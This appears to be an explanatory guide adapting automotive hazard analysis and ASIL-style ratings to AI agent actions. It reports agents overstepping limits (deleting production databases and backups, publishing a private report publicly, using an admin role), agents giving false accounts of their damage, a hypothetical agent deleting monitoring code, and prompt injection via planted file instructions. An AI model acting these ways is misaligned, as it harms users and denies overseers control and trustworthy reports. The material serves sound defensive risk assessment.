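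The last stage is to identify loss scenarios, which explain what could cause each unsafe action. The email might reveal the appointment because the agent had read every event in the calendar, nothing marked that one as private, and giving a reason seemed polite. The email might go out too early because the calendar service was slow to answer and the agent assumed its request had succeeded.

Inverting a hazard or an unsafe action gives a constraint. For example, the email must contain only what its recipient is allowed to see, and the agent must notify every attendee once the calendar has confirmed the change.

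### From constraints to enforceable rules

The model still has to interpret a constraint written in plain English. Doshi and colleagues turn theirs into rules that separate software can check before each tool call. Under the privacy rule, all event details must be hidden from people who are not attending, anything the agent derives from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be hidden from its recipient. The notification rule requires the agent to send the emails directly after each calendar update.

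The rules can interfere with each other. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid the agent to send email once it has listed the calendar's events. But the agent probably has to list the events to find the conflict, so this would also block the notifications that the other rule requires. They mention alternatives, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email or allowing only pre-approved templates.

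To apply the privacy rule, the software must be able to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose replacing MCP's optional hints with mandatory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. They tested this on a formal model of the system, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other and work as intended in the model. However, the result depends on correct labels, and the test used a model of an agent with three tools rather than a deployed agent.

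### Four causes of a dangerous action

Loss scenarios are the hardest part of the analysis to fill in from a blank page. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each can prompt a search for failures. Applied to the class "delete a branch on the shared server", they might produce the following:

| Cause | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve | Asked to tidy up local branches, it also deletes shared ones that look unused |
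| Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what the action will affect | It takes a colleague's branch for its own |
| Planted instructions: text in a file, web page or tool result hijacks the agent | A file in the repository contains a command to delete the main branch |
| Misaligned goals: the model pursues an aim of its own | It deletes a branch that would add closer monitoring of agents |

Anthropic tests its models for the fourth cause but had not seen it in practice when it published the list in early 2026. It also points out that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. The cause still affects which harms the team should consider, because an honest mistake will usually hit something close to the task, such as a branch with a similar name, whereas an attacker can aim for the most valuable thing within reach.

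Anthropic's list assumes that the tools work, so it leaves out some cases covered by Khoo and colleagues, who use three failure modes: the agent fails, someone manipulates it from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions. In an example of the third from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent pays an invoice but receives no confirmation. It tries again, which would be reasonable if the first payment had failed, and pays twice.

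### Harm from steps that are harmless alone

Supporters of STPA object to rating actions one by one. They argue that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so reviewing each part separately will miss them. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, and neither is wrong on its own, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the trip and gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable.

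Data theft can depend on a combination of an agent's capabilities. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls one web page or calendar invitation that such an agent reads can instruct it to fetch private data and send it out. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers conclude that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

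The objection is correct about how to find hazards, but teams still need to rank them because STPA produces long lists. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a program that uses language models to draft the analysis, and it generated between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A team cannot ask a person to approve everything on such a list, so it has to decide which entries matter most. STPA has no equivalent of the ASIL table for making that decision.

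A team can combine the two approaches by giving dangerous sequences their own entries in the list. It cannot check every sequence, since an agent with 30 action classes has 870 ordered pairs of different classes and 24,360 ordered triples. For data theft, the team can use Willison's three capabilities to narrow the search to sequences that end with data leaving the system. For money and bookings, it can look for limits that several calls share, such as a budget.

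### What STPA has found in frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI company's internal research agent and concluded that the method can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their most useful finding for a team setting tiers is that safety staff may correctly decide to shut an agent down but act too late, because the warning sat in a queue or the decision needed several sign-offs. A list of the agent's own actions would not reveal this problem, since the people supervising the agent take the unsafe control action.

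Neither study shows that the hazards it lists occur in practice. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data. They declined to rank their hazards because severity and likelihood estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They also expect other analysts using the same sources to draw different maps and find different hazards.

Stronger evidence that hazard analysis is useful in practice comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a modest amount of engineering time for Google but a large amount for a small company deploying a single agent.

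Language models can do some of the drafting. Tetteh and colleagues built a program that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and way of being unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping combinations, but its answers can still be bad. They warn that, without safeguards, such tools cite nonexistent safety standards and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

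### Starting from a ready-made list

It is quicker to start from risks that others have already collected, as Khoo and colleagues propose in their Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which is unrelated to the TrustX framework also abbreviated ARC. Khoo and colleagues' framework traces risks to an agent's components (the model, instructions, tools and memory), to the design of the system around it, and to its capabilities, such as running code or making payments. Each entry in the framework's risk register combines one of these sources with a failure mode and a resulting hazard.

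To use it, a team looks up the risks that apply to its agent, scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and keeps those that reach the threshold it has set for each score. For example, a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports starts with 38 risks. The company sets its thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks to address and 17 controls to put in place. A hypothetical agent that builds web apps starts with 48 risks, and 25 remain, partly because its owner sets a lower threshold for likelihood. One of the 25 is that the agent overwrites or deletes database tables, which scores only 3 for impact because the app never leaves a test environment.

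This takes far less effort than STPA, and developers without safety training could do it. But Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks that research or real cases support, so the register will be slow to cover new kinds of agent. They also leave risks from combinations of capabilities to a later review of the risks that remain after controls are applied. A small team could reasonably start with the register and save STPA for the few actions that can destroy data, move money or send information outside the company.

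### The form of a finished entry

Every method should produce entries that contain the action class, the failure, the situation in which the failure causes harm, and the harm. The example entries below are based on the cases above.

| Action class | Failure | Situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared branch | Deletes branches the user did not mean | A colleague's only copy of some work is on one of them | The colleague loses the work |
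| Email meeting attendees | Includes the reason for the change | The reason is a medical appointment | Colleagues learn about the user's treatment |
| Email meeting attendees | Sends nothing | The meeting has moved to an earlier time that day | Attendees miss it |
| Pay an invoice | Pays twice after a missing acknowledgement | The supplier will not return the extra payment | The company loses the money |
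| Post to a public page | Includes private data | The agent read a private file earlier in the task | Outsiders obtain the data |

The same action class can appear in several rows because some failures of an email tool, for example, can do far more harm than others. The last row records a sequence of actions by putting the earlier step in the situation column, so the team can rate the sequence like any other entry.

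The situation should be specific enough to estimate how often it arises. A team can investigate "a colleague's only copy is on the branch", but "in production" is too vague. The entry should also leave out any approval step or automatic check the team plans to add, to avoid circular reasoning.

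## Rating severity and exposure for an agent's action

Each entry in the finished list has a severity rating for the harm and an exposure rating for how often the situation arises. A team cannot copy either scale from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, because its severity scale covers only harm to people's health and its exposure scale is based on driving conditions.

### A severity scale for harms other than injury

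The four classes below are an illustration and do not come from a published standard.

| Class | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Nobody loses anything they would miss | The agent overwrites a scratch file |
| S1 | Someone suffers a small loss or an inconvenience | A shop refunds €30 to a customer who was not due it |
| S2 | Someone suffers a serious loss but can carry on | Colleagues learn about a user's medical treatment |
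| S3 | The loss endangers a life, a livelihood or a whole business, or seriously hurts many people | A company loses all its customer records |

Words like "serious" leave raters guessing, so the team also needs reference points for each kind of harm. An online shop might choose these:

| Kind of harm | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | An afternoon's notes | A team's work for a month | All customer and order records |
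| Money | Under €1,000 | €1,000 to €100,000 | Over €100,000 |
| Privacy | A stranger sees one customer's order | A stranger sees one customer's health details | Criminals obtain thousands of customers' passwords |
| Outage | The shop is offline for ten minutes | The shop is offline for a day | The shop is offline for two weeks |

The money limits suit the shop but can understate harm to its customers. A customer whom the agent wrongly charges €900 may be unable to pay the rent, which is closer to S2 than S1. The team should therefore rate a loss by its effect on whoever bears it. If the team counts only what the company would pay, it will leave out most harm to outsiders.

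The same command can belong in different severity classes depending on how much it affects. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check caught the commands. Stopping one frozen program would have been S0 or S1, so the severity rating has to be based on the full entry rather than the command's name.

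Other actions do harm only if something else follows. Another agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. A team that always rated the worst imaginable outcome, such as an attacker misusing that role, would put much of its list in S3. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) lets assessors record several pairs of severity and likelihood for one scenario. A team can similarly split the entry into excess access that nobody uses (S0) and excess access on an account that an attacker already controls (S3, but much rarer).

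### Whether unlike harms belong on one scale

The shop's table implies that losing a month of work is about as bad as exposing one customer's health details, which people could reasonably dispute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that scores can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, particularly when people use them to compare risks from different domains. It adds that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly, even qualitatively.

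But the team has a limited number of reviewers and has to decide which actions they should review. Without a common scale, it would still have to compare a privacy breach with an outage, but it would do so case by case and without recording its reasons.

Wisakanto and colleagues provide a table of six harm levels, with equivalents in deaths, dollars, lost jobs, environmental damage and other measures. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, level 2 at 20 deaths or $200 million, and level 3 at 700 deaths or $7 billion, so each of these levels equates one death with $10 million. At level 4 the table pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, which is only $1 million per death. An example elsewhere in the paper puts a loss of $500 billion at level 4, so the $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion. Readers can notice the discrepancy because the table defines its levels with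 numbers instead of only words such as "devastating".

The table's dollar thresholds are too high for most agents. A small company could lose its entire database and go out of business without the damage reaching $10 million.

A reasonable compromise is to use the same four classes for every kind of harm, rate each kind separately, and use the highest rating. The calendar agent's email is S0 for money, data and outages but S2 for privacy, so the entry gets S2. Averaging the four would give 0.5 and hide the privacy harm. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, risk management standards do not require a single value for each risk, so the team can keep the separate ratings on file for later readers to see which harm determined the result.

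### Keeping recovery out of the severity rating

The severity rating measures the harm an action would cause if nobody intervened and nothing were restored. Undo functions, backups and refunds count only toward the controllability rating. Otherwise, a single backup could lower both ratings.

Suppose an agent tidies a shop's cloud storage every day and might delete the live customer database, which the shop backs up every night. A team that breaks the rule chooses S1 for severity because the backup limits the loss to one day of orders at most, then counts the same backup again to choose C1 for controllability. The comparison below uses the carmakers' table only to show the arithmetic.

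| Case | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule followed, backup works | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Rule broken, backup works | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |
| Rule followed, backup fails | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Rule broken, backup fails | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |

The mistake persists when circumstances change. If someone discovers that the backups stopped working a month ago, the team will raise controllability to C3 but may well forget that the severity rating also relied on the backups. In that case, the entry gets a B when it should get a D.

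Carmakers leave a system's own safety mechanisms out of its ratings, but ISO (2018) lets them count outside measures that are available and sufficiently independent. For example, electronic stability control can make a chassis fault easier for the driver to handle. Similarly, a backup can improve the controllability rating if it is in an account the agent cannot reach, but it should not if it is on the same storage volume as the original.

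### Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10

A severity scale already in use shows what happens when recovery is part of the rating. To compare Claude Code's auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and Anthropic has published three reference points:

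| Score | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious enough to affect a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible and company-wide | Leaking a company's entire source code |

A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It needs to be separate from severity because a deletion the user ordered can be as severe as an accidental one without being the agent's mistake. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it does not depend on the cut-off of 7. However, the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and people who choose auto mode may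 differ from those who don't.

The harm scale combines reversibility, the reach of the damage and the kind of system affected. All three factors get worse together in the scale's three examples, but an action can be severe on one and mild on another. An agent that deletes the only copy of a student's thesis from a laptop does irreversible harm within a local workspace, while one that takes a whole company offline for ten minutes affects everybody there but may leave no lasting damage. The examples don't show how to score either case, and none of them involves harm to outsiders.

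A single combined score is enough to compare two groups of sessions, as long as the model grades both in the same way, but it is less useful for choosing a tier. For example, a new backup makes an action easier to reverse without reducing its reach, and a team with only the combined score cannot tell how far to lower it.

Anthropic's study of its customers' tool calls used a looser scale. A model scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10, using general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each score. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6, and trading cryptocurrency for profit 2.2. Anthropic considers these scores better for comparing actions than for measuring absolute risk. They are also averages over groups of similar calls, so a group with a low score could include a few very dangerous calls.

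### Exposure as a count of calls

The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends rating a car's exposure by duration for faults that take effect at once, such as headlights failing at night, and by frequency for faults that stay hidden until a particular event, such as an airbag that would not open in a crash. Frequency usually fits agents better because they act through separate calls. Duration makes sense for conditions that persist, such as an agent holding a password all day.

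For one action class, the calculation is

exposure = n × p

where n is the number of calls the agent makes per day and p is the share of those calls made in a situation where the failure would do harm. The classes below are again an illustration, with steps close to the carmakers' own. The last two columns show the smallest share of calls that would put an entry in each class.

| Class | How often the situation arises | At 100 calls a day | At 10,000 calls a day |
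|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | It cannot arise | (none) | (none) |
| E1 | Less than once a year | Any smaller share | Any smaller share |
| E2 | At least once a year | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 3.65 million |
| E3 | At least once a month | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| E4 | At least once a day | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The exposure rating for an action depends on how often the agent takes it. Suppose a situation arises in 1 call out of 10,000. An agent that makes 10 such calls a day would meet it about once in three years, which is E1. At 10,000 calls a day, the agent would meet it once a day on average, which is E4. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. An exposure rating from a small pilot can therefore be badly out of date a month after launch.

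As in the car standard, exposure does not include the failure rate. An agent that meets the situation every day but handles it correctly 999 times out of 1,000 will do harm about once in three years. One reason to leave the rate out is that it can change with every new model or set of instructions. But an action the agent gets wrong one time in ten then receives the same rating as one it almost never gets wrong.

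The illustrative scale also differs from the car standard by counting calls across the whole deployment. Carmakers rate exposure for an average driver, not for all cars on the road. If agents were rated per copy, a company could lower its exposure rating by spreading the same work over a thousand copies, without making anyone safer. Counting every call prevents this, but a company with millions of calls a day will find most of its entries rated E4, so exposure will hardly help it distinguish between them.

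Dividing situations too finely creates a similar loophole. ISO warns that a very detailed list of driving situations can lower the exposure of each one and so lead to an ASIL that is too low. Suppose an agent comes across a colleague's only copy of some work once a day, and these encounters are spread evenly over ten repositories. A single entry for this situation gets E4, but if each repository has its own entry, each situation arises every ten days and gets E3. ISO's remedy is to combine similar situations.

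### Copies that fail together

An average can also hide simultaneous failures. Copies of one model usually run on the same instructions, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading a new date format. All three would fail together one time in a million if their errors were independent, but one time in a hundred if the errors had a single shared cause.

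A team can give many simultaneous failures their own entry and rate the combined loss. For example, an agent might issue 1,000 wrong refunds on the morning after a model update. The total is the same as for one wrong refund a day over 1,000 days, but staff can correct one a day, while they may not notice 1,000 at once until the money has gone. At €30 each, the refunds come to €30,000, which raises the severity from S1 to S2 in the shop's table.

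Estimating how often such a failure will happen is much harder. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how healthcare providers that adopt similar models could all disadvantage the same group of patients. They call the lack of methods for modelling correlated failures across AI systems the most crucial gap in current research, so a team has no ready formula. It can at least list what the copies of its agent share, such as a model version, a set of instructions or a source of data.

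### Where the estimates can come from

Logs are the best source for rating exposure when the agent, or the staff who did the job before it, has already worked in the same setting. For example, a shop can count how many of last year's refund requests were ambiguous. Published figures are a poor substitute. Anthropic had to examine its customers' tool calls individually, without seeing the sequences they belonged to, and its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls per task. A company studying its own agent can link the calls in a session and tell which ones were tests.

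Logs are also weak evidence about attacks, because attackers choose when to act. For an entry about planted instructions, the team should count how often the agent reads content that outsiders can write, rather than how often it has been attacked so far.

Before launch, a team can estimate how often a situation will arise by running a trial in a staging environment, which is a copy of the live system for testing. Showing that a situation is rare takes a long trial. If it never occurs in n independent calls, the team can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 3/n of calls. After 3,000 calls without an occurrence, the situation could still arise in 1 call out of 1,000, or ten times a day at 10,000 calls a day. Ruling out E4 at that volume takes about 30,000 calls without an occurrence, and those calls have to resemble real use.

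The team can estimate exposure to some situations by inspecting the environment directly. Suppose 40 of the 800 branches on a shared server exist nowhere else, and the agent deletes 20 branches a week. If it picked them at random, it would delete an only copy about once a week, which is E3. But it will probably look for branches that seem abandoned, and those may be more likely to be only copies. The team should treat the once-a-week rate as a starting figure and adjust it for how the agent chooses branches.

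### When the numbers are too uncertain

The team can work out the exposure class from both its lowest and its highest plausible estimate. If both give the same class, the uncertainty doesn't affect the rating. If they give neighbouring classes, the team can take the higher one, as carmakers do when in doubt. If they give classes that are most of the scale apart, the rating is little more than a guess.

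In that case the team can drop exposure. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the United States road safety agency, concludes that severity could serve as the only measure when statistically valid probabilities are unavailable, and notes that severity alone can also work for software, as in the aviation standard DO-178C. For an agent, dropping exposure amounts to assuming E4, so actions that could cause severe harm but are hardly ever dangerous get extra supervision.

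*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which is about whole AI systems, recommends numerical estimates wherever possible. Where the margins of error are too wide, it recommends describing representative scenarios and assigning the top tier if a scenario happens in full and lower tiers if it happens in part. If even scenarios are impossible, it recommends basing tiers only on a system's capabilities. The paper considers cybersecurity a good candidate for numbers because it has established methods and incident reports, while damage to fundamental rights may always need a qualitative approach. By that standard, a team could estimate how often an agent pays an invoice twice but would have to describe in words how it might treat some customers unfairly.

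Probabilistic risk assessment, an established method in nuclear power and aerospace, is a middle option between exact figures and plain judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI by asking for ranges instead of single probabilities. Most of their likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Assessors split a scenario into steps, estimate the likelihood of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the estimates. They also record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result depends on them.

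An incident at Anthropic suits this treatment. When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. With invented numbers, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The task involves a private report | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 |
| The internal upload fails | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| The agent turns to a public site | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

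The first two steps make up the situation, and the third is the failure. A carmaker's exposure rating would cover only the first two steps, which occur together in somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, the situation occurs 10 to 1,000 times a day, so exposure is E4 even though the estimate spans a factor of a hundred. At 10 tasks a day, it occurs between once every 100 days and once a day, which could be anything from E2 to E4, so the estimate does little to determine the rating.

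Including the third step gives the full scenario a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 per task. Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood bands, however, apply to a whole assessment period, such as a year. Even at the low end, an agent with 10,000 tasks a day would publish a private report about every ten days, so it would almost certainly publish at least one within a year. A team that looked up the per-task figure would choose a band several steps too low.

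When there are several assessors, each first makes an independent estimate. They then compare the reasons behind any large differences and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. This guards against underestimating a risk, but larger teams will tend to produce stricter ratings because each extra person adds another chance of a high estimate.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare events are hard to validate and may not be perfectly reproducible. The workbook that accompanies their method was still an early version in initial user testing. A full assessment takes more time and expertise than many companies have for a single agent. The wide bands, the separate steps and the written reasons require much less of both, and a team can use them for the few entries where severity is high and exposure is uncertain.

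## Rating controllability: whether anyone can stop or undo the action

Controllability, the last of the three ratings, is how likely someone or something is to avert the harm once the failure has begun. In a car, this depends mostly on the driver's reactions. An agent may be working with nobody watching, but people can sometimes repair its damage afterwards, which is rarely possible after a collision. A team therefore has to ask whether anyone would notice the failure, have time to stop it, or be able to undo the damage.

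Engineers of driverless vehicles have a similar problem, because ISO 26262's definition of controllability assumes a driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the driver's reaction with the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback system in time. They accept a rating only with evidence, including the test conditions, the sample size and a cautious estimate of the success rate. Requiring the same evidence for agents makes sense, because an untested backup may not work.

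### A controllability scale for agents

People can avert harm by stopping an action partway or by reversing it afterwards. To stop it, they have to notice before the harm is complete. Reversing it usually allows more time, but the method has to work:

chance of averting the harm = chance of noticing before the undo expires × chance that the undo works

Suppose a shop's cloud provider keeps deleted databases for two days. If staff notice a missing database within that time in 98% of cases, and can restore it in 95% of those, they avert the loss about 93% of the time.

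The classes below are an illustration and do not come from a published standard, although the percentages are the carmakers'.

| Class | Chance of averting the harm | Typical reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically certain | The change has no effect yet, and anyone can discard it | A wrong sentence in an unsent draft |
| C1 | 99% or more | Someone would soon notice, and a tested undo is out of the agent's reach | A deleted product page that staff can restore from a separate copy |
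| C2 | 90% to 99% | People usually notice in time, but the undo takes effort or can fail | A duplicate payment to a regular supplier, who will normally return it |
| C3 | Under 90% | Nobody would notice in time, or there is no undo | An email that reveals a medical appointment |

As in the car standard, a high number means little control. The threshold for C3 is stricter than it may look, because a safeguard that fails even slightly more than one time in ten is rated C3.

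### How much time there is to stop it

Carmakers put a number on the time available. The fault tolerant time interval runs from the moment a fault occurs to the hazardous event it causes. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the condition that a system has to meet:

detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) lists how long a BMW automated driving system with two redundant channels has to respond to different faults. If one channel fails, the car has 200 milliseconds to switch to a working fallback. No driver could react that fast, so the car switches by itself and then asks the driver to take over. Some other faults, such as switching the system off by mistake, leave no time to respond, so engineers have to prevent them.

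Agents can also act too fast for their supervisors to stop them. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's account, from a since-deleted Reddit post, of Claude Code deleting 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") gives more detail. The developer had told the agent to make repairs on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While deleting the old copy, the agent followed the junctions into the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, but was supposed to delete only about 7,300.

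Assuming an even rate, the agent deleted about 470 live files a second. A developer who noticed after ten seconds and took another five to stop it would have lost about 7,000 files. A safeguard that took BMW's 200 milliseconds to react would still have allowed more than 90 deletions. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after it had finished.

Stopping a bulk deletion early saves some of the files, but many tool calls can't be stopped partway. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups, in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* attributes the loss to a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, which did not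 ask for confirmation. Nobody could stop the deletion after that call, just as nobody can stop an email after it is sent, so the interval for stopping either action is effectively zero.

Software can detect a failure much sooner than a person can. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents involving agents, contains them and restores the environment. Checking for incidents took a small fraction of the agent's total running time, but containing an incident and recovering from it typically took about as long as the task itself.

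### Working out the permitted delay

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the permitted delay between an abnormal action and an effective human override from the hazard analysis, the pace of the work, and the "fastest credible harm pathway", meaning the quickest realistic way for the action to cause harm. It rejects a single time limit for all actions. An agent supervising an industrial control loop may need an override almost at once, while a doctor's review before signing may be soon enough for an agent that drafts clinical notes.

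An online shop might work out its deadlines like this, with invented times:

| Action | Fastest credible path to lasting harm | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | The wrong person receives private details | A few seconds |
| Change a price | A customer buys at the wrong price | Five minutes |
| Approve a refund | The bank sends its next batch of payments | Four hours |
| Delete a storage volume | The provider's hold on the deleted data expires | 48 hours |

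Detection and reaction together must take no longer than the time in the last column. If staff review refunds every hour and can cancel one within ten minutes, they will meet the four-hour deadline, but a daily review would miss it. Nobody can stop the email after the agent sends it, so it is rated C3 unless something can reverse the harm.

Reaction time should include every step between the first warning and the override. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company and found that a warning can sit in a queue or wait for several people to sign off. A team that assumes an engineer is always at a desk will underestimate the delay at night and on weekends.

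Syed and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated the wider framework that includes this proposal. The word "credible" also leaves room for judgement. A team that uses the typical path to harm will set a deadline too long for the worst cases. A team that imagines an attacker waiting for every mistake may find that no person is ever fast enough. The proposal is still useful because it makes the team write down a path and a time, which their colleagues can dispute.

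### Whether anyone would notice

An agent that asks for permission before each action gives its user a chance to catch mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled experiment on how often people catch such mistakes. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval never ran anything dangerous.

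The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the figures Anthropic gives for the cases in which the two disagreed:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. That would still fall just short of C2 under the carmakers' percentages.

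The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start to approve them out of habit. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

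Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and may have approved commands they would have refused at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated and saw a command that was plainly dangerous, which probably improved their results. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain, but neither figure is a safe estimate for a different setting, such as an accountant approving payments.

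The flagged sessions described earlier also support this. Among them, unrequested serious harm was more than twice as common with manual approval as in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, which partly answers the objection about the testers.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. This contrast suggests that people engage more with an occasional proposal they can understand than with a stream of single commands. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate does not measure how often they catch danger.

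Many users no longer check every command before it runs. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that have nearly the same effect. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

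Schranner and colleagues note that carmakers' controllability ratings have to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as driving too close to the car in front. Clicking through prompts without reading them is at least as foreseeable, so the team should rate controllability for its actual users, including tired ones, rather than for an ideal user who reads every command.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to know when to stop an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt that told the user too little contributed to the problem. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic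 approval.

Noticing harm afterwards is easier, at least for lost files. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Most of those who never noticed had passwords or keys stolen silently, and security researchers reported the thefts. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, because people can't report harm they don't know about. Users also can't rely on the agent to warn them. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what happened.

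### Whether anyone can undo it

Programmers usually undo changes with version control, which stores earlier versions of a project's files. Git, the most common system, protects less than many users assume. Zhong and colleagues point out that it tracks only selected files inside a project and often excludes sensitive or very large ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent damaged this folder too, and Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. A copy of the history on another server would have helped, provided the agent's credentials did not allow it to rewrite that copy as well.

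Another approach is to hold changes back until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been applied, but only the user can make them permanent. By default, YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and undo it.

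In a test with 11 tasks that had hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents saw the damage as part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. The user still has to spot the damage in the final review, and a filesystem cannot hold back a payment or a change to a remote database.

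Service providers can build in a similar delay. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine with the broadest permissions available. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour hold now applies to the programming interface too.

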